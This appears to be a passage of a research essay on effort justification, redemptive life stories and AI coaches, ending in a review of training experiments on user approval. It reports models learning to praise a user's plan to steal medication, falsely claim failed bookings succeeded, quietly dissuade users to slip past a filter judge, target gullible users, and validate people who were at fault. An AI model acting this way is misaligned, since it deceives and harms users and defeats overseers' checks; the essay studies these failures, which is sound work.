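Recent findings have challenged dissonance theory, but their implications for effort are easy to overstate. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Most laboratories asked students to write an essay in favour of higher tuition fees, which most students oppose, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. Experimenters told some students to write the essay and gave others the option to refuse, while a third group wrote about something neutral.

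Dissonance theory predicts that students who felt free to refuse will change their minds more, because the others can tell themselves they had no choice. Vaidis and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups. Students in both groups ended up less opposed to higher fees than those who wrote the neutral essay. This fits dissonance theory, but it also fits the simpler idea that people can persuade themselves of a position by arguing for it.

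Critics replied that students in the low-choice group had felt fairly free, so the comparison was too weak. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) accept that these students felt freer than those in most earlier experiments. But they note that nine earlier studies found that low-choice participants felt even freer, and were still reported as support for dissonance theory. They also say that they tested one procedure and did not refute the theory.

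The experiment did not vary effort or suffering, so it does not challenge the results of Aronson and Mills. It does weaken one explanation of them, because the theory behind that explanation failed a large test of its best-known prediction, which makes it a less secure basis for other predictions. The explanations based on learned reward and on inferring value from hardship are unaffected.

The commentary's stronger criticism concerns sample sizes. Sleegers and colleagues reviewed 104 earlier essay-writing studies and found a median of 13.5 people per condition. A study would need about 86 per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology. Aronson and Mills had 21, which would have given them a little over a one in four chance of detecting such an effect. Small studies that reach statistical significance tend to overestimate effects,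 so the true effect of Aronson and Mills's embarrassment test, if there is one, is probably smaller than 0.7 standard deviations.

### Adding hardship and exaggerating it

Adding real difficulty is the only form of effort inflation with experimental support. Most of that support comes from small laboratory studies, and studies of initiations outside the laboratory count against it. Discounting is another obstacle, because runners who see ten hard sessions in next week's plan may quit before they reach the question.

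Whether the coach loses reward when people quit depends on whom the company surveys. In the earlier example, 100 people start a programme, 60 finish, and 54 of those 60 say it was worth it. Suppose that pointless extra sessions drive out ten more people and make the remaining finishers a little prouder, so that 47 of 50 say yes. A company that surveys only finishers would reward the extra sessions, because endorsement rises from 90 to 94 per cent. A company that surveys everyone who started, and counts each dropout as a no, would not reward them, because endorsement falls from 54 to 47 per cent.

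Even an effect that psychologists would consider small or unreliable could influence which version of the coach a company chooses. To reliably detect a rise in endorsement from 80 to 82 per cent, the company would need about 6,000 runners on each version, which a popular app could easily supply. It could then adopt the harsher version without knowing why it scored better.

There is much less evidence that exaggerating past difficulty makes people value the result more. The mug experiment comes closest to testing this. Everyone in the real version climbed the same 270 steps, and only the number of steps the mug was said to require varied. People were keener to keep the mug when that number was higher, but it never exceeded the number they had climbed, so nobody heard an exaggeration. In the version where people climbed nothing, a higher number made the mug less appealing. This may mean that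 claims about effort raise value only when people have exerted themselves. Marcowski and colleagues acknowledge that the result may also be due to the lack of a real mug in that version.

The runner really has worked hard. If the coach overstated how many miles she ran in the year, she could find the error in her training log. But the log doesn't record how much the miles hurt or how many other people would have given up, so the coach could exaggerate both freely.

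## Stories that redeem suffering, and what happens when an AI supplies them

The coach can also tell the runner what her hard year was for. "The fracture taught you patience" makes the injury the start of a success story. People tell themselves stories like this on their own, and psychologists have studied them for decades. More recently, researchers have built AI systems that help people retell painful parts of their lives. These systems resemble the coach more than the experiments on trauma and effort do, although their designers did not train them on users' endorsement of their own suffering.

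### Redemption sequences

The psychologist Dan McAdams calls part of a life story a redemption sequence if it moves from something clearly bad to something clearly good. A life story built around such sequences is a redemptive narrative. In his interviews, people describe key scenes from their lives, such as a high point, a low point and a turning point. Coders mark whether the bad turns into good in each scene. They can add points if the person also comes out stronger, closer to others or with a deeper sense of purpose.

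Coders score the story as the person tells it. If the runner says her fracture taught her patience, her story receives the point whether or not she became more patient.

In *Narrative Identity and the Redemptive Self*, McAdams recalls becoming interested in redemptive stories while studying highly generative American adults, who care strongly about future generations. PsyPost's *Thinking of your life as a novel* (2015) describes a study in which he and Guo looked for five themes in adults' life stories, including misfortune followed by a good outcome. All five were strongly associated with how generative people said they were. Redemptive narratives were also stronger among people with better mental health.

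Stories that redeem suffering might make people happier and more caring. But people who are already happy and caring may find such stories easier to tell, or their hardships may really have ended better.

There is some evidence that the stories people tell about themselves predict what they do later. In a 2013 study by the psychologists William Dunlop and Jessica Tracy, newly sober alcoholics described their last drink. Those who told it as a story of changing for the better were more likely to be sober some months later. This is stronger evidence than a correlation at one point in time, because the story came before the outcome. It gives the coach's designer some reason for hope, since a redemptive story was a sign of real improvement. But people whose recovery was already going well had more reason to tell a hopeful story. The participants also told their stories without a coach that stood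 to gain from them.

### Retelling a life as a hero's journey

Benjamin Rogers and colleagues tested causation directly by changing how people told their life stories. Their 2023 paper, *Seeing your life story as a Hero's Journey increases meaning in life*, reduces the plot that the mythologist Joseph Campbell outlined in 1949 to seven elements: a protagonist, a shift in circumstances, a quest, a challenge, allies, a transformation and a legacy. Participants identified each element in their own lives and then joined them into one story. The team reports in Scientific American that it tested this exercise in six studies with more than 1,700 participants. People who retold their lives this way felt that their lives had more meaning.

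The writing exercise could not have changed how much people had already grown from an illness or a divorce. It raised their sense of meaning while that past growth stayed the same, and a coach rewarded for endorsement could exploit this kind of gap. The participants were not judging whether their suffering had been worth it, but an exercise that changes how people see their whole lives would probably affect that judgement too.

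Most of the other outcomes also concerned people's outlook. PsyPost's *The Hero's Journey* lists a greater sense of flourishing and a more positive view of personal problems, and the paper reports more resilience to life's challenges. Resilience is the closest of these to growth, and if it lasted, the retelling itself would have done people some good.

People who had done the exercise also saw more meaning in an ambiguous grammar task, even though it had nothing to do with their lives. Perhaps the exercise made them more inclined to find meaning in anything.

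The wording of the writing prompts may have contributed. A blog page called *hero journey* reproduces them, and the one for transformation asks people how they grew on the way to becoming who they are. Like the Posttraumatic Growth Inventory, this prompt leaves little room for someone who didn't grow. Rogers and colleagues see the plot's flexibility as a strength, writing in a passage that ScienceAlert quotes that "most any life can be restoried as such". This is encouraging for someone who thinks their life is a mess, but a designer can't use a plot that fits almost any hardship to tell which hardships led to growth.

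### Audiences that want a good ending

People also tell redemptive stories because listeners like them. In *Redemptive Stories and Those Who Tell Them are Preferred in the U.S.* (McLean, Delker and colleagues, 2020), Americans rated stories about six types of traumatic event and preferred redemptive stories and the people who told them. McLean and colleagues list the "compulsory nature of storying trauma" and the risks of such expectations among the implications. Someone whose suffering taught them nothing has to invent a lesson or accept that listeners may like them less.

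*Sharing Our Stories*, a conference poster by Wasinger, Costabile and Boytos (2022), reports that people use redemptive storytelling less with those they are close to. If that holds up, the runner might tell her sister that the fracture was a miserable waste of six weeks but tell an app that it made her stronger.

These expectations also vary between countries. *Study explores how culture shapes the stories we tell about adversity* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes research by Ariana Turner and colleagues, who found that both the themes of such stories and their links to well-being differed across cultures. Blackie and others have suggested that people in Britain may favour stories of recuperation, in which someone slowly learns to live with lasting scars. The John Templeton Foundation's *Your Hero's Journey* raises the possibility that tragedy suits some lives better than a hero's journey.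 The runner could find meaning in either kind of story without claiming that the fracture was good for her.

An AI trained on Americans' ratings could pick up their preference for a silver lining without anyone intending it.

### An AI narrative therapist

Narrative therapists help clients replace a story dominated by a problem with one they prefer. *Reframe Your Life Story* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an AI narrative therapist called the Interactive Narrative Therapist (INT). It runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones, and works through four stages. The table uses invented questions to show how each stage might go with the runner.

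| Stage | What INT does | What it might ask the runner |
|---|---|---|
| Trust building | Learns what happened and offers comfort | What was the spring like for you? |
| Problem externalisation | Gives the problem a name separate from the person, then explores its effects and why they matter to her | When the Quitter shows up, what does it stop you doing? |
| Re-authoring | Looks for moments that contradict the problem story and links them to her values and future plans | You went back to the track in June. What does that say about you? |
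| Re-membering | Explores how important people shaped her and how she shaped them | Who wouldn't be surprised that you kept going? |

At each turn, the model classifies which stage the conversation has reached and selects among two to four levels of depth within that stage. It then retrieves the five most relevant replies from a store of expert examples and writes a response in a similar style. Its instructions call for short, warm messages with one question each. Under them, change should come from the client's own knowledge, and the model should never assume.

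Feng and colleagues measure progress by counting "innovative moments", a term from psychotherapy research for passages in which the client departs from the problem story. Early ones include trying something new or seeing the problem differently. Advanced ones focus on how the client has changed, such as a client saying that she used to panic but is no longer so easily defeated. The score, called salience, is the number of words in the client's innovative moments divided by the total number of words both sides say.

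Feng and colleagues first tested INT on 260 simulated clients, which they created with GPT-4o from profiles of real people who had sought emotional support. This part of the evaluation is weak because they also used GPT-4o as the therapist and to grade the conversations.

The test with people was better. Two hundred adults aged 18 to 30 each talked about a personal difficulty for at least half an hour with one of three versions of INT or one of seven ordinary language models instructed to act as narrative therapists. They then rated the conversation out of 5. The full version of INT averaged 3.42 for changing how participants understood themselves or their story, while the best ordinary model averaged 2.56. The full version was rated no more reassuring than GPT-4o without the added planning (3.09 against 3.11). Only 20 people used each system, and they rated it right after a single session.

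Trained coders also scored ten conversations per system. Advanced innovative moments made up 19.4 per cent of all words with INT and 10.8 per cent with plain GPT-4o. These percentages count the therapist's words as well as the client's, so shorter therapist replies raise the score. In a separate comparison with 30 people, INT's replies averaged 66 words and users' messages 39, compared with 113 and 32 for plain GPT-4o. Users therefore supplied about 37 per cent of the words with INT and 22 per cent with plain GPT-4o. If messages in the main test had similar lengths, advanced moments took up about half of the clients' own words with both systems, and INT's higher score came almost entirely from its shorter replies.

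Shorter replies might still help, since they leave a client more room to think, but that isn't the benefit the score appears to show.

### When redemptive language is the score

A more basic difficulty is that INT steers clients towards talk of change and then scores higher when they talk that way. The measure has some basis, since Feng and colleagues cite research in which clients who moved from early to advanced innovative moments tended to do better in therapy. But that link could weaken once these moments become a target, as in Goodhart's law. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that longer studies are needed to establish whether the moments lead to better well-being.

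Their own simulations show how the sign can fail. One ordinary model, Doubao-1.5-pro, drew out more innovative moments than INT (42 per cent of words against 35) but scored much lower on therapy quality (3.00 against 3.71). Feng and colleagues think the simulated clients were too compliant and made superficial progress. A real user who wants to please a friendly coach or end the conversation could do the same.

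The measure rewards protest as well as redemption. Protest includes objecting to the problem and criticising those who support it, so the runner would probably get credit for saying that nobody should have had her training on that shin. Protest made up less than 2 per cent of the words in INT's conversations with people, while advanced action and reflection made up 18 per cent. This may be because people were discussing ordinary difficulties rather than complaining about a coach.

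Automated scoring could make things worse. In *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models*, Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could detect "positive meaning making", which they define as reporting a positive change or outcome from a negative experience. The texts came from writing exercises by women aged 21 to 30 with a history of mental illness. With its best prompt, GPT-5.4 found 94 per cent of the texts that human coders had marked as positive meaning making, but the coders had rejected 23 per cent of the texts it flagged. Some of these were mostly about harm, with a brief remark such as "shown me that I can get through anything", whereas the coders wanted a more substantial rethinking of the experience.

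That result is respectable for research, where a careful team can correct for the errors, but it would be easy to exploit as a reward. The coach could tell the runner in October that the fracture had shown she could get through anything, and the scorer might give the coach credit when she repeated the phrase in December. Even a perfect scorer would have this problem, because it would detect only that she reports a benefit, which the coach could have suggested.

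### Windows and questions

Another design keeps the AI's story visibly separate from the user's. *The House with a Million Windows* (Kommers, Hemment and colleagues, 2026) presents a piece of interactive fiction in which a lost traveller reaches a strange house and tells its gatekeeper a true story of up to 300 words. Through each window in the house, the traveller sees a version of their story that a language model has written as a famous author might have told it. They can ask for changes, and afterwards they can see the book and the rules behind each version. After three windows, they write their story again in their own words.

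Forty people tried it. Their average score on a narrative identity questionnaire, which measures how far people rely on stories to understand who they are, rose from 4.55 to 4.75. The study had no control group, so just writing the same story twice might have had the same effect. The new stories were more positive overall, but on another measure they also expressed more sadness, fear and anger, which is a good sign if the aim is to make the stories fuller rather than happier.

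Ten experts also reviewed the system, and many found the model's prose clichéd. Some still found its mistakes useful, because disagreeing with a version helped them work out what they thought had really happened. An AI coach rewarded for endorsement would have little reason to offer a version the runner might reject.

The windows also favour particular endings. Kommers and colleagues criticise the hero's journey for assuming a happy ending, but in their instructions for a version in the style of *Pride and Prejudice*, the protagonist's troubles get worse and then resolve, and the protagonist grows by questioning their own assumptions. The runner could look through that window and learn that she had misjudged her training plan. A window inspired by Edgar Allan Poe tends towards despair, and the experts thought some users might need a warning. Someone who sees both versions can at least tell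 that the ending depends on who is telling the story.

Other tools ask questions and leave the writing to the user. Kommers and colleagues describe ExploreSelf, a journaling system in which people write an entry before the AI suggests themes and questions for reflection. This protects authorship better than a finished story does, because the user's words come first. But Kommers and colleagues also say that such systems aim to rework past experiences towards positive themes. INT asks questions too, and a question can include a conclusion. For example, "What did the fracture teach you?" lets the runner choose the lesson but assumes there was one.

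### Should an AI offer a meaning at all?

People can easily underrate the case for having an AI supply these stories. Many people who could use a therapist never see one, and Feng and colleagues cite limited access and stigma as reasons for building INT. Some people are also stuck in a painful, false story about themselves. A runner who believes her fracture proves she ruins everything might benefit from a coach that points out the weeks when she trained sensibly. Rogers and colleagues found that their exercise worked by getting people to reflect on parts of their lives and connect them into a coherent story, and someone in distress may need help with that.

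Stories can also bring quick relief. Bhattacharjee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Perfectly to a Tee*, asked 346 young adults to name a negative thought that often troubled them, such as falling behind their peers. They then randomly assigned each participant to read either a human-written story or one that GPT-4 had adapted to the participant's situation. Both kinds of story described someone making progress with a similar problem. Among online workers, belief in the negative thought fell by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale with the AI's stories and 0.26 with the human-written ones. Among students, it fell by 0.65 and 0.49, a difference that was not statistically significant.

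Participants gave these ratings immediately after reading, and nobody checked whether the negative thoughts were false. If the runner's thought "I trained too hard and got hurt" is true, believing it less is no improvement. Some participants also found the stories too positive for situations they could not control.

The study also shows how an AI can give a false impression of cause and effect. GPT-4 introduced each story with "Here's someone's experience that might resonate with you". The originals came from real people's accounts, but the adapted versions added details the reader had just typed in. A reader could take such a story as evidence that an approach had worked for someone in her position, when no such person existed. A few readers found the match too close to be believable.

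A redemptive narrative contains a similar causal claim about the user's life. The comparisons of reported with measured growth give reason to doubt such claims even when people reach them on their own. The coach can say with great confidence that the fracture taught the runner patience without knowing whether it did.

A comforting mistake about the fracture can do harm even after the bone has healed, because the runner may sign up for another season, and what she believes about last year will affect which schedule she chooses. If she thinks the fracture made her the runner she is, she has less reason to ask for a gentler plan or to find another coach. If she never trained again, it would be fair to call the mistake harmless.

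The risk is greater while the suffering continues. A story that promises a good ending gives people a reason to stay where they are, whether that is a training plan, an exploitative job or a violent relationship. Press reports describe chatbots that gave a user's crisis a spiritual meaning, which could also delay help. Feng and colleagues warn that reframing someone's story at the wrong moment can hold back progress.

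Kommers and colleagues ask whether people who let an AI write for them also let it construct their identity. A friend might also suggest what a hardship meant, but usually only once, and to someone who can weigh it against what other friends say. The AI coach can repeat its version every morning for a year and give the same one to thousands of runners. Kommers and colleagues cite evidence that AI assistance already makes people's writing more alike.

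### Finding a meaning or being handed one

A useful first check is who put the meaning into words. The instructions for INT's automated scorer already distinguish between a new meaning that the client produced alone, one that she developed after a prompt, and one that the therapist supplied and she accepted. Feng and colleagues do not break down their results this way, but a company could do so for its coach. If most users' lessons first appeared in the coach's messages, the coach is supplying them. The check would miss leading questions, so someone would also have to read what the coach asked.

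Those questions should allow for the possibility that nothing good came of the hardship. "Did anything change, for better or worse?" is better than "How did you grow?", which assumes that something good did. The coach's response to the answer matters as much as the wording of the question. If the runner says the injury was pointless and the coach keeps returning to the subject until she finds a lesson, she was never really free to give that answer.

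When an AI interprets a user's suffering, it can offer several versions with different endings and let the user decide on the final one. It should also separate what it knows from what it is guessing. For example, an AI coach can truthfully tell an injured runner that she missed six weeks and came back in June. The runner should judge for herself whether this made her patient, and she can judge better if the coach also tells her that an easier schedule might have prevented the fracture.

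When her shin hurts in April, she needs to know whether to stop running and see a doctor. She can wait until the injury has healed to decide what it meant, if anything.

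## Training experiments: what models learn from users' approval

The AI narrative therapist asks about change because its designers instructed it to. A coach rewarded for endorsement might learn to do this without instructions, if runners who hear redemptive stories are more likely to endorse their suffering. No published experiment appears to have tested this. But researchers have trained language models on users' approval of individual replies, and found that the models readily learn to please whoever rates them.

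Earlier research had already suggested that raters were part of the cause of sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants. The assistants gave warmer feedback on an argument if the user claimed to have written it. When users doubted its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98 per cent of questions. Sharma and colleagues also examined 15,000 pairs of replies that crowdworkers had compared. Whether a reply matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply the crowdworkers preferred, though they also favoured truthful replies. Optimising replies against the preference model used to train Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

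A study from Meta suggests that raters favour agreement less than this history implies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined the same crowdworker data and two other collections. The crowdworkers preferred the more validating reply in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the less validating one in 24.9 per cent. The gap was smaller in the other collections, and it was often largest where the user was right and agreeing was therefore appropriate.

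The exceptions matter for the coach. When users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on replies to their own prompts. It was 3 points among the crowdworkers, who rated replies as if they had written the prompts, and slightly negative in a collection from annotators in five countries. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people are more biased towards agreement when they grade replies to their own prompts, as the runner would. These results fit that conjecture, but the collections differ in many other ways.

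### How a slight preference grows

Even a weak preference can have a large effect on a trained model. Shapira and colleagues trace the extra reward for agreement to comparisons between a reply that agrees with the user's mistake and one that corrects it. Developers commonly convert raters' choices into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, where the difference in reward between two replies is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. If raters choose the agreeing reply 60 per cent of the time, its reward is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the correction's.

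If raters prefer every agreeing reply to a non-agreeing one by 60 to 40, idealised RLHF at an optimisation strength of β = 5 raises agreement from half of a model's replies to 88 per cent, although the raters' preference does not change.

Training can reduce agreement even when raters prefer the agreeing reply in most comparisons. Suppose they favour it by 55 to 45 in nine comparisons and reject it by 95 to 5 in a tenth. The average log-odds then favour correction, so weak training would make the model agree less. Strong objections to flattery could therefore protect users, provided the training data includes the cases that provoke them.

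The effect also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If agreement earns one extra point at β = 1, a model that agreed in 1 per cent of its replies will agree in 2.7 per cent after training, while one that agreed in half will agree in 73 per cent. A model is unlikely to vary its answer about the capital of France. It has much less evidence when the runner asks whether her fracture made her patient, so training can change its answer more.

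Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for replies that agree with a false claim, by just enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. They prove that this correction changes the trained model as little as possible, but they have not tested its exact form. It also requires someone to know which claims are false.

### Thumbs-up from simulated users

RLHF usually relies on paid raters who will never act on the advice they rate. Williams and colleagues studied what happens when the rating comes from the user who asked for help. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety, and had it talk to simulated users. A second language model took the user's point of view and scored each reply from 1 to 10.

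The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method that makes replies marked as good more likely and replies marked as bad less likely. The updated model talked to more simulated users, and the process repeated until their satisfaction stopped rising. The experiments covered four settings:

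| Setting | What the simulated user brought | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A strong wish to do something harmful, such as gambling or stealing | To encourage it |
| Booking assistance | A request for a booking that failed with an error the user could not see | To claim success, or to steer the user away from booking |
| Action advice | Uncertainty about trying something harmful, such as smoking or neglecting medication | To leave out the dangers and nudge the user towards it |
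| Political questions | A question that revealed the user's politics | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In the therapy-talk setting, a pharmacist with a gambling problem said she was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it. The trained model called the plan clever and said it was proud of her. The original model had almost always behaved acceptably in this setting, but a few rounds of training were enough to make it give harmful replies. Larger models from another developer, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

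Action advice is closer to the coach's case than therapy talk is, because the model can earn higher ratings by changing what the user does next. In the simulation, users who took the harmful action had a good experience, which could lead them to rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to make the action more likely. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, since harmful actions don't reliably make people happy. But a runner who finishes a marathon usually feels good for a while, whether or not her training was sensible.

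When the researchers had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Such text may not reflect how a model reached its answer. Still, an AI coach trained on users' endorsement might argue convincingly that an injured runner needs to keep going, and a company should not count that argument as evidence that she needs to.

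### Singling out exploitable users

Many people would give a thumbs-down to a therapist who encouraged them to steal. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated therapy users into an exploitable group that would reward harmful encouragement and a group that would not. The model received background notes that described each exploitable user as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and each of the others as independent.

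The model learned to encourage the harmful wishes of users in the exploitable group even when they were only 2 per cent of all users, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. This selective behaviour earned the most approval, because encouraging or discouraging everyone would have displeased one of the two groups.

The model learned the harmful behaviour even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In a version with equal numbers of exploitable and other users, the only clue was whether a user liked red or blue, and the model learned the behaviour faster than before. The researchers also gave both groups identical opening messages, so that the model had to tell them apart by how the conversation went. It then behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with exploitable users and 20 per cent of those with other users, so its mistakes harmed people who had never rewarded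 such advice.

An AI running coach would have much more information about its users than a favourite colour. After a few months, it might have evidence of which runners are grateful for being pushed and which complain. If the grateful runners are also those who find it hardest to admit that a year was wasted, training on users' approval could teach the coach to push those runners the most.

### Why safety data and filters fell short

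Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up to three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. The examples did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

The researchers then used another language model as a judge to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in therapy talk and political questions, the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations left after the judge had removed most of the plainly harmful ones. In booking assistance and action advice, the judge missed subtle manipulation.

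Filtering made the booking assistant harder to catch. Without the filter, it learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, which users would eventually discover. Adding the filter led it to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. This happened even though the researchers had told the judge that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

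A company could have the same difficulty with its coach. A filter might easily catch a message ordering a runner to train on a fracture. It would be more likely to pass a sympathetic one that mentions how proud she will be in December, although that message might keep her running just as effectively.

### When the model cannot tell who wants validation

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested what a model learns when some users privately want validation and the model isn't told which ones. The experiment used RLVER, an existing system for training empathetic chatbots, in which the reward is a simulated user's emotional state at the end of a conversation. About a quarter of RLVER's simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong.

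Zhang and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and varied only the share of these validation-seekers, from 0 to 12, 24.6 and 50 per cent. They then gave each copy 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask readers who was in the wrong. Readers had found half of the posters at fault. A reply counted as validation only if it told the poster they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs.

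Before training, the model validated 34 per cent of the posters who were at fault. Training without any validation-seekers left that figure almost unchanged. For every 10 percentage points added to the validation-seekers' share, validation of at-fault posters rose by about 3 percentage points according to one AI judge and 4 according to another. Two people who labelled a sample of replies largely agreed with the judges.

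Asking for honesty gave posters no measurable protection. When at-fault posters asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong, training with validation-seekers still raised validation by 11 points, compared with 13 when they made no specific request. The data are consistent with the request having blocked anywhere from none of the rise to about a third of it. If the same held for a coach, a runner who wanted the truth about whether her fracture had been avoidable could still get the reassurance that other runners had rewarded.

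The emotion score doesn't seem to be the only cause. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a general rating of the whole dialogue, from a judge that wasn't shown the user's goal or the emotion score. Models trained with users half of whom sought validation still validated at-fault posters who asked for honesty more often than models trained with no validation-seekers. The gap was 13 points, compared with 17 under the emotion score. The dialogue included the users' reactions, so the judge probably inferred their preference from those.

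### Readiness to validate and ability to judge

The trained model might have become worse at recognising who was at fault, or it might have recognised fault as well as before and validated people anyway. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, can separate these explanations. It treats the model as if it scored each post for how blameless the poster seems and validated everyone whose score exceeds a threshold. Posters who were not at fault tend to score higher, but their scores overlap with those of posters who were.

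Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the groups' average scores. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold, and a lower criterion means that the model validates people more readily. If H is the share of not-at-fault posters whom the model validates and F is the share of at-fault posters whom it validates, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Before training, H was 61 per cent and F was 34 per cent, which gives a d′ of about 0.69 and a c of about 0.07.

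As the share of validation-seekers rose from 0 to 50 per cent, the model became readier to side with both at-fault and not-at-fault posters, though it could still tell them apart at least as well as before. By one judge's labels, c fell by 0.46 and d′ rose slightly, by 0.12. Applied to the original model's figures, those changes imply that it would validate about 79 per cent of not-at-fault posters and 50 per cent of at-fault ones.

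Validation also became slightly less informative. With equal numbers in each group, 36 per cent of the people the original model validated were at fault, compared with about 39 per cent at the implied new rates. However, the number of at-fault people who were told they had done nothing wrong grew by almost half.

An AI coach could pass a test of its judgement and still fail in this way. Given two training logs, it might correctly pick the runner whose fracture was avoidable, then tell both runners that their injuries had made them stronger. Teaching it more about sports medicine wouldn't solve that. Zhang and colleagues suggest changing the mix of users in training, for example by adding users who reward the model for challenging them. They also tried penalising unwanted validation, but the results varied between training runs.

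### Hidden wishes and visible ones

When Zhang and colleagues told the model each user's goal during training, it learned to target validation at those who wanted it. It validated at least 96 per cent of posters who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, but gave at-fault posters with other goals less validation than the original model did. Something similar happened in therapy talk, where the model could tell from background notes which users would reward encouragement.

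A simple calculation shows why hiding users' goals from a model leads it to validate everyone. Suppose siding with a user who is at fault scores 3 points more than candour if the user wants validation, and 1 point less if they don't. If the model can't tell these users apart, siding with all of them scores higher on average once more than a quarter want validation. The loss with other users is probably smaller when the fault is less obvious, so as the share of validation-seekers grows, siding with the user scores higher in more cases.

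The training conversations fit this explanation. A user's opening message was a poor guide to what they wanted. Validation, which other users had rewarded, rose from 71 to 92 per cent among users who wanted to reflect on or analyse their situation.

The two patterns need different checks. A company can detect a general shift by measuring how often its coach validates people who are in the wrong. It could easily miss targeting if it looked only at that average, because even if the coach went from never validating 2 per cent of its users to always validating them, the overall rate would rise by only 2 points.

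A real AI coach would know little about a runner in her first week and a great deal by December. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a message that invited undue agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 7 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Giving the models another user's profile made little difference. The researchers didn't train the models on approval in this test, so it shows only that personal information can increase agreement before any such training.

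Standard tests detected neither pattern. When 2 per cent of users in therapy conversations were exploitable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on sycophancy and toxicity. Zhang and colleagues' main models also scored within about 4 points of the original on Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy test. Another test counted warm replies as validating even if they pointed out the poster's fault, so it measured kindness more than agreement.

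There are also signs of the general shift outside these controlled experiments. According to both judges, five of six usable empathetic chatbots released by other teams were more likely than the models they were built from to validate at-fault posters who asked for honesty. This evidence is weaker because the released models differed from the originals in several ways, and because one of the two models for which the researchers had preregistered a prediction did not clearly show the effect.

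### Warmth can bring agreement with it

A model can become more agreeable even if nobody rewards agreement. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the AI's replies in about 3,700 exchanges from real conversations, making them warmer while keeping their content. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies. Nature published the research in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

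In the 2025 version, warmth training raised error rates by an average of 7.4 points across questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The increase was 11 points when users stated a false belief. When users said they were sad, it was 11.9 points, compared with 6.8 points for the same questions without personal details.

The models did about as well as before on most tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they hadn't simply become less capable. Two models trained on the same conversations in a cold, direct style made about as many errors as the originals, or fewer. Warmth itself therefore seems to have caused the extra errors. A designer would naturally want a coach to be warm with an injured runner in April, when she most needs accurate advice.

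Scoring criteria written for appealing values can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write criteria for judging replies on values such as supportiveness. Its supportiveness criteria rewarded replies that validated users' views and penalised replies that challenged them. The researchers then trained a small model with AI judges that followed either the criteria for a value or criteria for its opposite. Inappropriate agreement was 6 points higher with the supportiveness judge and 4.7 points higher with the judge for "narrative integrity", a value with obvious appeal for an AI that helps people make sense of their lives.

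These examples were unusual. The researchers had searched for 20 values likely to encourage agreement, and the average difference across them was only 3 points. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. But the difference grew steadily as training continued, which suggests a short trial could make such a bias look negligible.

### How far this is from the runner's case

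All these experiments concern replies, mostly to a single message. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten turns, but the training was unstable and did not significantly increase harm compared with one or two turns. They expect better training methods to change this, but nobody has shown that a model can learn to manage a person's opinion over a year. Hindsight feedback, which people give once the consequences of advice are known or simulated, is somewhat closer to the coach's delayed question.

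Training may also push in a different direction. In therapy talk, the model won approval by telling people they could do what they already wanted, whereas a coach rewarded for endorsement in December could gain by refusing the runner's request to stop in April. Williams and colleagues distinguish between exploiting flaws in how people give feedback and lastingly changing people's values or preferences. They think most of what their models learned was the first kind. The endorsement problem depends heavily on the second, for which these experiments provide much less evidence.

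The simulated users are another weakness, because researchers decided which of them would reward bad advice. Zhang and colleagues note that their result depends on users who reward validation more than other replies. But real ratings have similar flaws. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), which used people's "love" reactions as a training signal, warns that a reward model based on them alone would mainly favour a positive tone. Williams and colleagues point to an experiment by Wen and others in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who evaluated them.

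The trained models were small, mostly with 3 to 27 billion parameters, and most were well behind the best current systems. A stronger model might better understand what its developers intended, and the tiny effect of user profiles on Claude 4.6 Opus is encouraging. But a stronger model might also be better at finding out what each user will reward.

### An experiment on endorsement itself

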